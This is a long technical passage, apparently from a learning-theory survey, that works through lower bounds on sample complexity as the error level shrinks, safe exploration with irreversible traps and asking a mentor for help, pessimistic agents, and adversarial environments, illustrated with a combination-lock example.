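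At moderate error levels, the gap is limited. If an agent makes 450 trials on average, the chance that it makes more than 4,500 is at most 10%. Stopping it at 4,500 trials therefore gives a fixed budget ten times the average and adds at most 0.1 to δ.

### As δ goes to zero

Lowering the permitted error δ from 0.001 to zero adds one trial on the noiseless lock. With success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, zero error is impossible, because any record of successes and failures could have come from either rate. Removing the limit on the number of trials doesn't help, because the lower bound on the expected number of trials also goes to infinity as δ goes to zero.

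The number of trials doesn't always keep growing as the permitted error δ shrinks, however. Blais and Brody analyse a list of m bits that contains either no ones or ⌊m/2⌋ ones. An algorithm reads random entries and declares that there are no ones if it finds none. With m = 1,000, ten entries are enough for an error below 0.001, and each further entry at least halves it. After 501 entries the error is exactly zero, because a list with 500 ones can't have 501 zeros. Blais and Brody's lower bound therefore grows as ln(1/δ) only until it reaches the order of m. This limit doesn't apply to a worn lock, which produces new noise on every trial.

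For many natural questions about finite lists, the logarithm doesn't appear. For example, an algorithm that may be wrong a third of the time must still read a fixed fraction of the list in the worst case to decide whether most of the bits are ones. Reading the whole list multiplies the number of reads by at most a constant and makes the answer certain.

### Repetition

A simple way to lower δ is to run the whole learning procedure several times with fresh random draws. If the agent can check whether a run succeeded, it needs only one success. If each run fails with probability 0.1, the probability that three runs all fail is 0.001. If the agent can't check but the answer is yes or no, it can take a majority vote, and nine runs are enough to bring the error below 0.001. Either way, the number of runs grows in proportion to ln(1/δ).

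Voting takes many runs when each run is barely better than a guess. If a run is right with probability (1 + γ)/2, a reliable vote takes on the order of 1/γ² runs. For runs that are right 51% of the time, γ is 0.02 and 1/γ² is 2,500. This is the same scaling as the 1/ε² for noisy trials, because the agent is again trying to find out which of two answers comes up slightly more often.

On the noiseless lock, repetition wastes trials even though the agent can check its answers. Three separate runs of 900 trials take up to 2,700 in total, while a single run reaches the same δ with 999 if the agent remembers which codes have failed. Repetition also doesn't correct errors that all the runs share. If the agent's environment class leaves out the true environment, every run may fail in the same way, and a vote will then return the same wrong answer.

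### Many tasks at once

Suppose an agent has 1,000 separate learning tasks, and the chance that it fails at least one must be at most 0.05. By the union bound, a failure probability of δ = 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005 per task is enough. This raises ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to 9.9. If each task requires the agent to distinguish a success rate of 0.5 from one of 0.6, the minimum average rises from about 130 trials per task to about 485. With a million tasks, ln(1/δ) would be only 16.8.

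Blais and Brody show that dividing effort among the tasks more cleverly can reduce the expected number of queries by at most a constant factor. Their theorem covers k copies of any yes-or-no question, each about a different list, where the chance of getting at least one answer wrong may be at most δ ≤ 1/20. Answering all k takes an expected number of queries at least of the order of k times the expected number needed to answer one with an error of about δ/k. They also construct a question for which answering k copies takes on the order of k log k times as many queries as answering one, with a permitted error of 1/3 in both cases. They leave open whether an equally strong theorem holds for the maximum number of queries.

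*A Strong Direct Sum Theorem for Distributional Query Complexity* (2024) explains that a slightly weaker result is much easier to prove. First, answering k copies with error δ takes at least on the order of k times as many queries as answering one copy with error δ. Second, repetition reduces the error on one copy from δ to δ/k but multiplies the number of queries by about log k. Together these give a lower bound that is weaker than Blais and Brody's by a factor of log k, which is about 7 for 1,000 tasks. Removing that factor took more sophisticated techniques.

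### Hard at one error level, easy at another

A distribution over environments can be almost as hard as possible at one value of δ and trivial at another. Suppose the code is 000 with probability 0.2, and is otherwise equally likely to be any of the remaining 999 codes. To succeed 99% of the time, an agent needs 988 trials, compared with 990 under the uniform distribution. To succeed 20% of the time, it needs one trial, compared with 200.

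The permitted error matters most in proofs about many tasks. Ben-David and Blais describe an observation by Shaltiel about distributions that usually give a hard input but have a small probability of giving a trivial one. If that probability is 1%, about ten of 1,000 tasks are trivial, which hardly reduces the total work. But if the agent knows that all 1,000 tasks have the same answer, it can look for a trivial task and copy its answer to the rest, which may be much faster than solving a single hard task. Blais and Brody handled a related problem in their proof by also allowing algorithms to answer "don't know" with a limited probability.

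For the lock, the uniform distribution is the hardest at every δ. Ben-David and Blais show that for some questions, no single distribution is hardest at every δ. In their example, the first bit of a list determines the question. If it is 0, the algorithm must determine whether the next m bits contain an odd number of ones. If it is 1, the algorithm must determine whether most of the last m² bits are ones. For m = 100, being right two thirds of the time on every list takes on the order of 10,000 queries, because of the majority question. Being right slightly more than half the time still takes at least 100 queries, because of the odd-or-even question.

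Any single distribution over these lists is far too easy at some error level. If the distribution ever includes the majority question, an algorithm can be right slightly more than half the time with two queries, by reading the first bit and one random bit from the majority part. If the distribution never includes that question, 100 queries are enough to always be right, although the worst case takes on the order of 10,000.

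Ben-David and Blais prove a somewhat weaker result. Let R be the number of queries needed in the worst case for an error of at most 1/3. For every yes-or-no question about finitely many possible inputs whose answer is not always the same, there is a single distribution over the inputs on which, for every γ, being right with probability (1 + γ)/2 takes at least on the order of γ²R queries. The factor γ² is natural, because if an algorithm were this accurate on every input with far fewer queries, repeating it and taking the majority answer would reduce the error to 1/3 with fewer than R queries.

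Their proof uses algorithms that answer with a probability instead of a yes or no. An algorithm that gives the true answer a probability of p receives a score of

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

A probability of 0.8 for the true answer scores 0.5, a probability of 0.5 scores 0, and a probability of 0.2 scores −1. If an algorithm's expected score is s on every input, combining about 2/s runs gives a reliable answer, so the algorithm can't use many fewer than sR trials. Ben-David and Blais then prove a minimax theorem for the ratio of trials to score. The theorem gives a single input distribution on which this ratio is at least of order R for every algorithm, whatever its score. An algorithm that is right with probability (1 + γ)/2 can score at least γ²/2 by reporting suitable probabilities, so it needs at least on the order of γ²R trials on that distribution.

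### Very small δ in reinforcement learning

Some algorithms for MDPs match the lower bound only when δ is extremely small. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* analyses a method that uses a simulator to sample every action equally often in every state at every step. The method estimates the transition probabilities from these samples and picks the policy that would be best if the estimates were exact. The proof applies the union bound to all S states and all A^(SH) deterministic policies, and arrives at a number of samples of the order of

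$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + S H \ln A\right).$$

As δ goes to zero with everything else fixed, the first term in the brackets dominates, and the number of trials matches the paper's lower bound up to a constant factor.

However, δ may have to be extremely small before ln(1/δ) dominates the bound. For the noisy three-digit lock, with S = 114, A = 10 and H = 9, there are 10^1026 policies, and a union bound over all of them adds about 2,360 to the logarithm. By comparison, ln(1/δ) is 3.0 at δ = 0.05 and reaches 2,360 only when δ is about 10^−1026. At δ = 0.05, an earlier bound for the same method, which grows as H⁴ but has only ln(SAH/δ) in the brackets, is about 20 times lower, ignoring constants. Optimality in the small-δ regime is therefore almost no guide to the number of samples this lock needs at any δ that someone would choose.

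### A policy that is good enough

Often the agent needs only a policy that meets a fixed standard, not the best policy or one within ε of it. On the worn lock, where the right code works 60% of the time and the other 999 work half the time, the standard might be a code that works at least 55% of the time. The agent can first find a promising code with low confidence, then test that code alone until it is sure. When δ is small, each tenfold reduction in δ adds only about 450 trials, because the agent needs more evidence about just one code.

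If all 1,000 codes work half the time, the agent has to report that none is good enough. A smaller δ then requires more evidence about every code, because any one of them might be good enough. Each tenfold reduction in δ adds about 460,000 trials.

*Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Li and Cheung, 2026) proves that MDPs show the same asymmetry. Let g be the gap between the best policy's expected reward and the threshold. The paper's algorithm, BEE-GPI, alternates between exploring for a candidate policy and running that candidate to test it. If a good enough policy exists, the δ-dependent part of BEE-GPI's expected number of trials is on the order of H² ln(1/δ)/g², with no factor of S or A. If none exists, every algorithm needs at least on the order of HSA ln(1/δ)/g² trials in the worst case.

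The reduction in trials applies only to confirming the candidate. Finding one still takes at least on the order of H²SA/g² trials in the worst case, however large δ is. For moderate values of δ, this search can easily take more trials than the test that follows it.

Li and Cheung also ran BEE-GPI on two small MDPs with four states, two actions and eight steps per trial, at δ = 0.001. In 20 runs per setting, it needed significantly fewer trials on average than an existing algorithm for finding a near-best policy, even though they gave the other algorithm the exact gap g. A good enough policy existed in every test, so the results don't cover the case where none exists, which takes more trials. For bandits, which have one state and one step per trial, *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (2026) gives a new lower bound for the case where a good enough option exists.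 It also gives an algorithm that is optimal up to some logarithmic factors, whether or not such an option exists.

All these numbers grow without limit as g shrinks. Li and Cheung cite a proof by Degenne and Koolen that if the best option lies exactly at the threshold, the expected number of trials is infinite for any fixed δ below 1/2. No finite record is enough to distinguish a code that works exactly 55% of the time from one that works very slightly less often. An agent can avoid an infinite expected number of trials if it may also accept codes that fall short of the threshold by up to ε, but the number then grows as 1/ε² in the worst case.

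## Proofs about staying safe when mistakes are permanent

An agent that survives its mistakes can usually lower its chance of failure by trying more times. After a permanent mistake there is no next trial, so a proof has to bound the agent's chance of never making such a mistake.

### One choice between two doors

Suppose an agent must open one of two untried doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a trap that gives no reward. There are two possible environments, one with the trap on the left and one with the trap on the right. Everything the agent can observe before choosing is the same in both.

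An agent that opens the left door with probability p ends up in the trap with probability p in one environment and 1 − p in the other. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. A coin flip gives exactly 1/2 in both environments, so the value of the game is 1/2. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

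The statistical methods for noisy problems don't help here because they need data that are more probable in one environment than in the other, and the divergence between the two environments' records is zero until the agent opens a door. After that the data identify the trap perfectly, but the agent can no longer use them.

The agent may also have the option of waiting, which is safe and pays w per step. Over T steps, waiting has a regret of (1 − w)T, while flipping a coin at the start has an expected regret of about T/2. No mixture of waiting and choosing has a lower worst-case regret than the better of these two, so the minimax regret is about

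$$T \cdot \min\left\{1 - w,\; \tfrac12\right\}.$$

An idle action therefore allows the agent to stay safe, but its regret still grows in proportion to T.

### Many unfamiliar steps

Suppose the agent has to get through H steps, and only one of the A actions at each step is safe. Any other action leads to a trap, and the safe action at one step gives no information about the safe action at the next.

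While a deterministic agent is alive, all it has observed is its own survival, so its actions form a fixed list. If every sequence of safe actions is equally likely, the list matches the right one with probability A^(−H). By Yao's principle, every randomised agent then has a chance of survival of at most

$$A^{-H}$$

in some environment. An agent that picks actions uniformly at random achieves exactly this chance in all of them. For three steps with ten actions each, it is 1 in 1,000. For 20 steps with two actions each, it is about one in a million.

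If K of the A actions are safe at each of H unfamiliar steps, the highest chance of survival an agent can guarantee is (K/A)^H. With 99 safe actions out of 100, that is 37% over 100 steps, but only 0.004% over 1,000.

These numbers depend on every step being unfamiliar. If the same action were safe at every step, an agent that survived the first step could repeat its action, and its chance of surviving would be 1/A for any H. So an agent's chance of surviving depends heavily on whether what it learns in one situation applies to the next.

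If the agent returned to the start after each mistake and saw where it went wrong, the problem would be as easy as the chain lock. Without resets, more time only exposes the agent to more danger.

Suppose, for example, that an agent explores less and less, so that its risk of falling into a trap at step t is 1/t, starting from step 2. Its chance of surviving T steps is

$$\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac34 \cdots \frac{T-1}{T} = \frac1T,$$

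which goes to zero even though the risk per step does too. With a risk of 1/t² instead, the chance of surviving forever is 1/2. In general, an agent whose risk at each step is below 1 has a positive chance of surviving forever only if the risks add up to a finite total.

### How average regret hides the loss

Lattimore and colleagues pointed out that comparing an agent with the best it can still do from its current position leaves out the reward it lost by entering a trap. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

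Averaging can also hide the loss. Suppose an agent's chance of surviving each of T steps is 1 − 1/√T, while a reference policy always survives. For T = 10,000, the agent has a 99% chance of surviving each step but only about a 2 × 10^−44 chance of surviving all of them. By the standard used in most of learning theory, the agent still succeeds, because the per-step differences in survival probability add up to √T, which is sublinear, so their average goes to zero as T grows.

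The regret bounds for MDPs avoid this problem by assuming resets or a finite diameter, so that no mistake is permanent.

### An agent that tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that even a very weak standard of learning is dangerous without such an assumption. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the expected future reward of its policy approaches the best achievable from its current position. This standard is weak because it sets no time limit and an agent can meet it even inside a trap.

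Cohen and colleagues prove that if such an agent is in an environment that meets a condition described below, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to cause its destruction. They call this second outcome "incapacitated".

The proof begins with a plan that the agent could follow for some number of steps whenever it is in a certain recurring situation. If the agent only ever carries out the plan five times, then there is another computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the plan is carried out a sixth time, and afterward gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never carries out the plan a sixth time, so it observes the same things and behaves the same way in both environments. In the other environment, it repeatedly misses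 the chance to get the maximum reward forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore carry out every such plan infinitely often.

If one of these plans destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent survives n separate attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.01, this bound falls below 1% after 459 attempts.

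The two-door argument shows that an agent can't safely try an unknown action, because it may be a trap. This proof shows that an agent that never tries the action risks missing out on paradise. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing a great opportunity.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

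- The agent has to be prepared for every computable environment. If it knows that no untried plan leads to permanent bliss, the proof fails.
- The true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's expected future reward never approaches the maximum. (The conclusion holds for all the asymptotically optimal agents known when the paper appeared, even without this condition.)
- "Inaccessible" means that after some time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause the event with even a small fixed probability. Calling this incapacity is an interpretation. As the paper notes, nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself, but an autopilot that can't crash its plane has lost most of its control over it.

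The theorem also concerns the limit, so it gives no time by which the agent is destroyed. For *weakly* asymptotically optimal agents, which only have to be near-optimal on average over time, the conclusion is slightly weaker, namely that the event happens or becomes inaccessible at a positive fraction of steps.

The theorem does not apply to a Bayesian agent that only maximizes expected reward, because such an agent may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Trying again is then worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5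 from the sure action, so the agent gives up. It may never find a better action, but it could rule that out only by continuing to try everything.

### Survival as a product

An agent could avoid this dilemma by asking someone who knows which actions are safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when asking is enough.

In this model, an agent faces T situations in one continuous run. Each situation is an input x, a list of n numbers, and the agent responds with an action y. The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of all the payoffs is therefore the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, even if the risks at different steps are not independent.

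Instead of acting on its own, the agent can ask a mentor, who takes the action that the mentor's fixed policy π prescribes and lets the agent see it. The agent never observes payoffs, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi(x_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

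When the agent asks, it gets the payoff for the mentor's action. As T grows, the agent's total expected regret must go to zero, not just its average regret per step. The agent must also become self-sufficient, so the number of times it asks must be *sublinear*, meaning that it goes to zero as a fraction of T.

The agent also needs some reason to believe that the mentor's advice in one situation applies to another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which says that for some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

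$$|\mu_t(x, \pi(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi(x'))| \;\le\; L \, \lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The left side is the change in the chance of survival when the agent, facing x, does what the mentor would do in x′. If L = 0.5 and x and x′ are 0.01 apart, doing this lowers the chance of survival by at most 0.005.

### Why a mentor and similarity aren't enough

Even with both, worst-case expected regret goes to 1 for any agent that asks a sublinear number of times (Theorem 4.1 of the 2024 paper). This means there are environments in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

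The hard environments have two actions, and inputs drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. The interval is divided into f equal sections, and a fair coin flip for each section decides which action is safe there. The safe action always has a payoff of 1. The payoff of the wrong action is 1 at the edges of the section and falls at slope L to

$$1 - \frac{L}{2f}$$

in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. Asking the mentor in one section therefore reveals nothing about any other section.

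The proof uses f = √(gT) sections, where g is the number of times the agent can ask and T is the number of steps. The agent then never asks in most of the sections, and its mistakes there are still dangerous enough to add up. If there were only g sections or fewer, the agent might be able to ask in all of them. With T sections, the wrong action would hardly be dangerous, and even an agent that was wrong at every step would survive with probability at least about e^(−L/2), or 61% for L = 1.

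A rough calculation shows the effect. A wrong action costs L/(4f) on average over a section, and the agent is wrong about half the time in sections where it hasn't asked. Its total loss over T steps is therefore about LT/(8f), and its chance of survival is about

$$\exp\left(-\frac{LT}{8f}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{L}{8}\sqrt{\frac{T}{g}}\right).$$

If g is a vanishing fraction of T, the ratio T/g grows without limit and the chance of survival goes to zero. With L = 1, a million steps and 100 questions, there are 10,000 sections and the chance is about four in a million. (The formal proof uses more cautious constants and shows only that it is below about 46% in this example.)

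Plaut and colleagues complete the proof by averaging over all the coin flips, as in Yao's principle. The result holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance.

In this construction, no single action is as dangerous as the wrong door. With 10,000 sections, the worst mistake has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent fails because it makes about half a million mistakes and their risks accumulate.

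### When asking for help works

The hard environments need more and more sections as T grows, so the mentor's policy can become arbitrarily complicated. Theorem 5.2 gives a positive result for cases where this can't happen. It requires the agent to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and meets one of two conditions.

One possibility is that the class has finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. The inputs must then also be "smooth", meaning that no region of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution, for some fixed σ. The other possibility is the stricter condition of finite *Littlestone dimension*, which limits the number of mistakes an adversary choosing the inputs can force on a learner that finds out the right action after each step. For example, the class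 of policies that switch from one action to the other at some threshold between 0 and 1 has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing inputs from the range where the learner is still unsure.

The algorithm combines two rules:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the class. At random times it asks the mentor and reduces the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer. To act, it draws a policy according to the weights.
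2. Before taking the action that this policy proposes, the agent looks for the most similar earlier input on which it saw the mentor take that action. If even this input is too far away, the agent asks.

The first rule limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits the damage from each one. For inputs described by one number, with a million steps and L = 1, the agent makes on the order of 100 mistakes, and each costs at most 0.0001. Its total regret is then around 0.01, and it asks on the order of 100,000 times. (These figures leave out constants, logarithms, and the dependence on σ and the dimension of the class.)

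In general, expected regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)), again up to logarithmic factors. Both fall much more slowly as n grows. To ask on only 10% of steps, the agent needs about a million steps if n = 1, but about 10^42 if n = 10. The agent also needs a lot of computation, because it must keep a weight for every policy in the finite set. In the example with a million steps, a class with a VC dimension of 5 may require about 10^28 weights.

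Plaut and colleagues also show that finite VC dimension and smooth inputs aren't enough without local generalisation. Suppose any departure from the mentor's policy is fatal, and the mentor always takes the same action except on a short, unknown stretch of inputs of length 5/T. Over T steps, at least one input falls in this stretch with probability 99.3%. An agent that asks on only 1% of steps has no way to recognise the first such input, so it most likely doesn't ask and doesn't survive. Local generalisation rules out this environment because if the usual action is safe just outside the stretch, it must be almost safe inside.

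The guarantee is only relative to the mentor. If the mentor's chance of survival goes to zero, the agent can have low regret and still be almost certain not to survive. This can happen even if the mentor never does anything dangerous. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing each day until someone repairs it, and the mentor doesn't know how. An agent that copies the mentor's caution then has a 37% chance of getting through 100 days.

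### From survival to reward

Plaut, Zhu and Russell ended their paper by asking whether an agent can earn high rewards as well as survive in an MDP with traps and a single run. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues answered yes for MDPs with infinitely many states, under similar assumptions about the policy class and the states. Here local generalisation means that if the agent does what the mentor would do in a nearby state, the probabilities of the next state change by at most L times the distance between the two states.

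The proof divides regret into two parts. The first is the reward the agent loses by reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached. The second is the reward it loses by choosing worse actions than the mentor would have chosen in the states it does reach. The first part includes losses from traps, and it can be large because the agent may lose all later rewards after one wrong step.

Rewards are at most 1 per step, so a single departure from the mentor's path can lose at most T over a run of T steps. If the total risk of harmful departures over the whole run is at most R, the expected loss is at most about R × T. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe makes R go to zero as T grows, so the loss is sublinear. The survival problem needs a bound on total regret because, if R stayed at 5%, the agent could lose 5% of the available reward however long it ran.

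The agent's regret and its number of questions are both of the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring factors that depend on the class and the states. For n = 10, average regret falls to 0.1 per step only after about 10^22 steps, ignoring constants. Plaut and colleagues call these bounds "barely sublinear" and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also has to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to recognizing every unfamiliar situation. Suppose a doctor has told the agent how to treat a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray. A 3.1-millimetre spot probably needs the same treatment, but if the risk rises sharply at 3 millimetres, a distance based on size alone would be misleading.

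### An advisor who sometimes knows best

The agents in these theorems learn to do about as well as their mentor. Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) shows that an agent can do better than its advisor if, as Plaut and colleagues (2025) summarize the result, the advisor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The agent's average regret relative to the best policy then goes to zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

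In each state, the agent takes only actions it has already seen the advisor take there. This is safe because the advisor never takes an unsafe action, and the best action eventually becomes available to the agent because the advisor demonstrates it. If the advisor picks the best action 5% of the time, the agent has to ask the advisor an average of 20 times in a state before it sees that action, or 2,000 times for 100 states. The method therefore requires a finite number of states. It also assumes finitely many candidate environments, and its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states.

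Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and stops handing over control. This holds in any computable environment, including those where no state recurs, but the guarantee does not bound how long learning takes.

A mentor of this kind needs to know less than a supervisor who vetoes dangerous actions. The supervisor has to recognize every dangerous plan the agent comes up with, including plans no human would think of, while the mentor only has to act safely and may avoid many dangers without being aware of them.

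### Pessimistic agents

In *Heaven or Hell*, the agent would be safe if it treated every untried door as a trap and asked for help. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) turns this strategy into an algorithm. The agent assigns probabilities to a countable set of possible environments. At each step, it selects the most probable environments until their total probability reaches β, then finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of them. It lets a mentor act instead if that policy's worst-case expected reward is zero, or if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

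This prevents new kinds of disaster because, for any event E that has never happened, the true environment has a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. All the data so far fit both equally well, so the agent can't rule out the twin. If β is high enough, the twin is among the environments the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks another action or asks the mentor. This argument uses the same kind of indistinguishable pair that proves a lower bound for other agents.

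Let w be the probability that the agent initially gives to the true environment, and c·w the probability it gives to the twin. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

the agent never causes E unless E has happened before. Nobody has to define E or tell the agent that it is bad. However, E must be simple enough to compute for the twin to be in the agent's set of environments.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w = 0.001 and c = 0.01, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a while at first can raise w considerably. In the limit, their agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor for help goes to zero, but they prove no rates for either. The algorithm is also intractable in general.

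Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar behaviour more simply. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. Once it consistently gets high rewards, it sees little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. Suppose L = 99 and a familiar policy is worth 0.9. The agent prefers a new plan that would otherwise be worth 1 only if it puts the chance of a permanent reward of −99 below 0.1%. If the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over.

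The agent also occasionally hands control to a randomly chosen mentor to learn from what the mentors do. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it becomes competitive with its best mentor, with regret of order T^(2/3 + ε) for any small ε > 0. They also prove that the agent's own optimising policy never triggers a simple, checkable condition before a mentor has.

This improves on a result that holds only in the limit, but the time scales are still long. At step t, the agent starts a period of mentor control with probability t^(−1/3), and the period lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, mentors are in control about 70% of the time around step one million and about a quarter of the time around step one billion. With L = 99, a single mentor and an initial belief of 0.001 in the true environment, the bound on the agent's shortfall is uninformative until about 4 × 10^16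 steps. Lowering L would tighten the bound, which grows with the square of L, but would also make the agent less cautious. If the agent considers every computable environment, as in the theory that inspired it, its ideal version can't be computed.

### Safe starting points and recoverable damage

Some methods give the agent knowledge in advance instead of a mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe algorithms that satisfy unknown safety constraints while learning. These start with a policy known to be safe with some margin, observe how close they come to violating the constraints, and periodically return to the start. According to Cohen and colleagues, other methods allow only actions that probably leave a way back or lead to states similar to those the agent has already seen.

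Suppose a robot tips over on slopes steeper than 30 degrees, and the slope is known to change by at most 2 degrees per metre. If the robot starts on a 20-degree slope, everywhere within 5 metres is safe. It can move within this area, measure the slope at other points, and extend the safe area from there. The robot never takes a risk, but it also never crosses a steep ridge to reach flat ground on the other side, even if a single jump would get it there. If the slope can change by more than 2 degrees per metre, safety is no longer guaranteed.

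If damage is recoverable, an agent can learn by trial and error which actions are unsafe. Suppose there are 50 unsafe actions, each of which causes visible damage 10% of the time, and safe actions never cause damage. An agent that stops using an action once it causes damage needs ten tries on average to identify each unsafe action, and it suffers at most 50 incidents however long it runs. Agustin Castellano and colleagues have proved that an agent can detect unsafe actions after a finite expected number of trials in settings of this kind. The method requires someone to accept the damage, so it doesn't work for traps.

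### Warnings

All the impossibility proofs about traps rely on environments that look identical until it is too late to avoid the trap. Kosoy and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, have debated whether real environments are like this, or whether an agent can usually learn of a trap before reaching it.

Even an unreliable warning makes a large difference. Suppose a light in front of the two doors flashes on the side of the safe door 60% of the time and on the other side 40% of the time, independently at each step, and the agent can watch it for as long as it likes before choosing. By the same divergence argument as for two success rates, the agent needs an average of at least 33 flashes to choose correctly with probability 95% in both environments. This is now an ordinary statistical problem, because more observations reduce the chance of disaster and take only time.

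Many real dangers come with warnings. Cliffs are visible, and poisons often make people ill in doses too small to kill them. Plaut and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after a serious but survivable case of food poisoning, and note that their model doesn't capture this kind of learning.

However, a warning is useful only if the agent knows what it means. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the light favours the safe side or the side with the trap. There are now four possible environments, and if all four are equally likely, the flashes carry no information about which door is safe, so the agent can again guarantee no better than a coin flip. It could find out how the light works by watching it in front of other doors, where a mistake does no lasting harm. But this helps only if the light works the same way in front of these two doors, and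 the agent can't check that without opening one of them.

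## Environments that change or respond to the agent

Unlike a trap, which stays fixed, some environments change between trials or respond to the agent's actions, so what the agent learned earlier may no longer be true. Theorists attribute these changes to an *adversary*, which can represent a real opponent or any unpredictable process.

### Four adversaries and one lock

An adversary's power depends mainly on when it has to commit to its choices. The table shows the lowest average number of trials a randomised agent can guarantee on the lock with 1,000 codes.

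| When the adversary commits to a code | Expected trials |
|---|---|
| Before the first trial | 500.5 |
| Only when its own answers leave a single code | 1,000 |
| Afresh before each trial | 1,000 |
| After seeing each guess | Infinite |

An adversary that chooses the code as it answers can keep saying "wrong" until only one code is left untried, so the agent needs at least 1,000 trials to open the lock. Trying the codes in random order saved almost half the trials against a fixed code, but it saves none here because the adversary can respond to each guess as it comes. The agent can't detect this, since the answers are always consistent with some fixed code.

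If the adversary draws a new code at random before each trial, every guess has a 1/1,000 chance of being right. The average is again 1,000 trials, but remembering failed codes doesn't help, and the number of trials has no upper limit. The lock has a 37% chance of still being shut after 1,000 trials. An agent that guesses uniformly at random still averages 1,000 trials even if the adversary chooses each new code deliberately. An agent that guesses from a fixed list may never succeed, because an adversary that knows the list can always avoid the next code on it.

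An adversary that changes the code after seeing the guess keeps the lock shut forever.

Yao's principle applies directly when the code is fixed or redrawn, with nature choosing a distribution over codes or over sequences of codes. It also covers the other two adversaries if each column of the game's table represents a rule for responding to the agent instead of a code. One such rule is to answer "wrong" while an untried code remains. Against this rule, every deterministic agent needs at least 1,000 trials, so every randomised agent does too. A table that contains only fixed codes still gives a valid lower bound for this adversary, but a weaker one of 500.5 trials.

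An adversary is *oblivious* if it fixes all its choices in advance and *adaptive* if it can react to earlier trials. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, allow an adaptive opponent. The opponent may know the game and the agent's algorithm, and may even see the agent's policy for the coming trial before choosing its own, but it can't foresee the agent's random draws.

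### What the agent competes with

When the code changes on every trial, finding it once gives no information about the next trial, and a strong enough adversary can make success impossible for any agent. Theorems about changing environments therefore bound regret relative to a reference policy. This is usually the best fixed choice in hindsight, meaning the single action or policy that would have earned the most over the same T trials.

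Suppose the adversary redraws the code before each of 10,000 trials. An agent opens the lock about 10 times on average, and the best single code in hindsight would have opened it about 22 times, so the agent's regret is about 12. Someone who knew every code in advance would open the lock about 9,990 more times than the agent, but no agent without that knowledge could narrow the gap.

The agent can't compete with even this modest reference policy if the adversary sees its action first. On a lock with two codes, the adversary can always switch to the code the agent didn't enter. The agent then earns nothing, while one of the two codes would have worked in at least half of the T trials, so regret is at least T/2. Useful guarantees therefore require the adversary to commit to its choice before the agent randomly draws an action.

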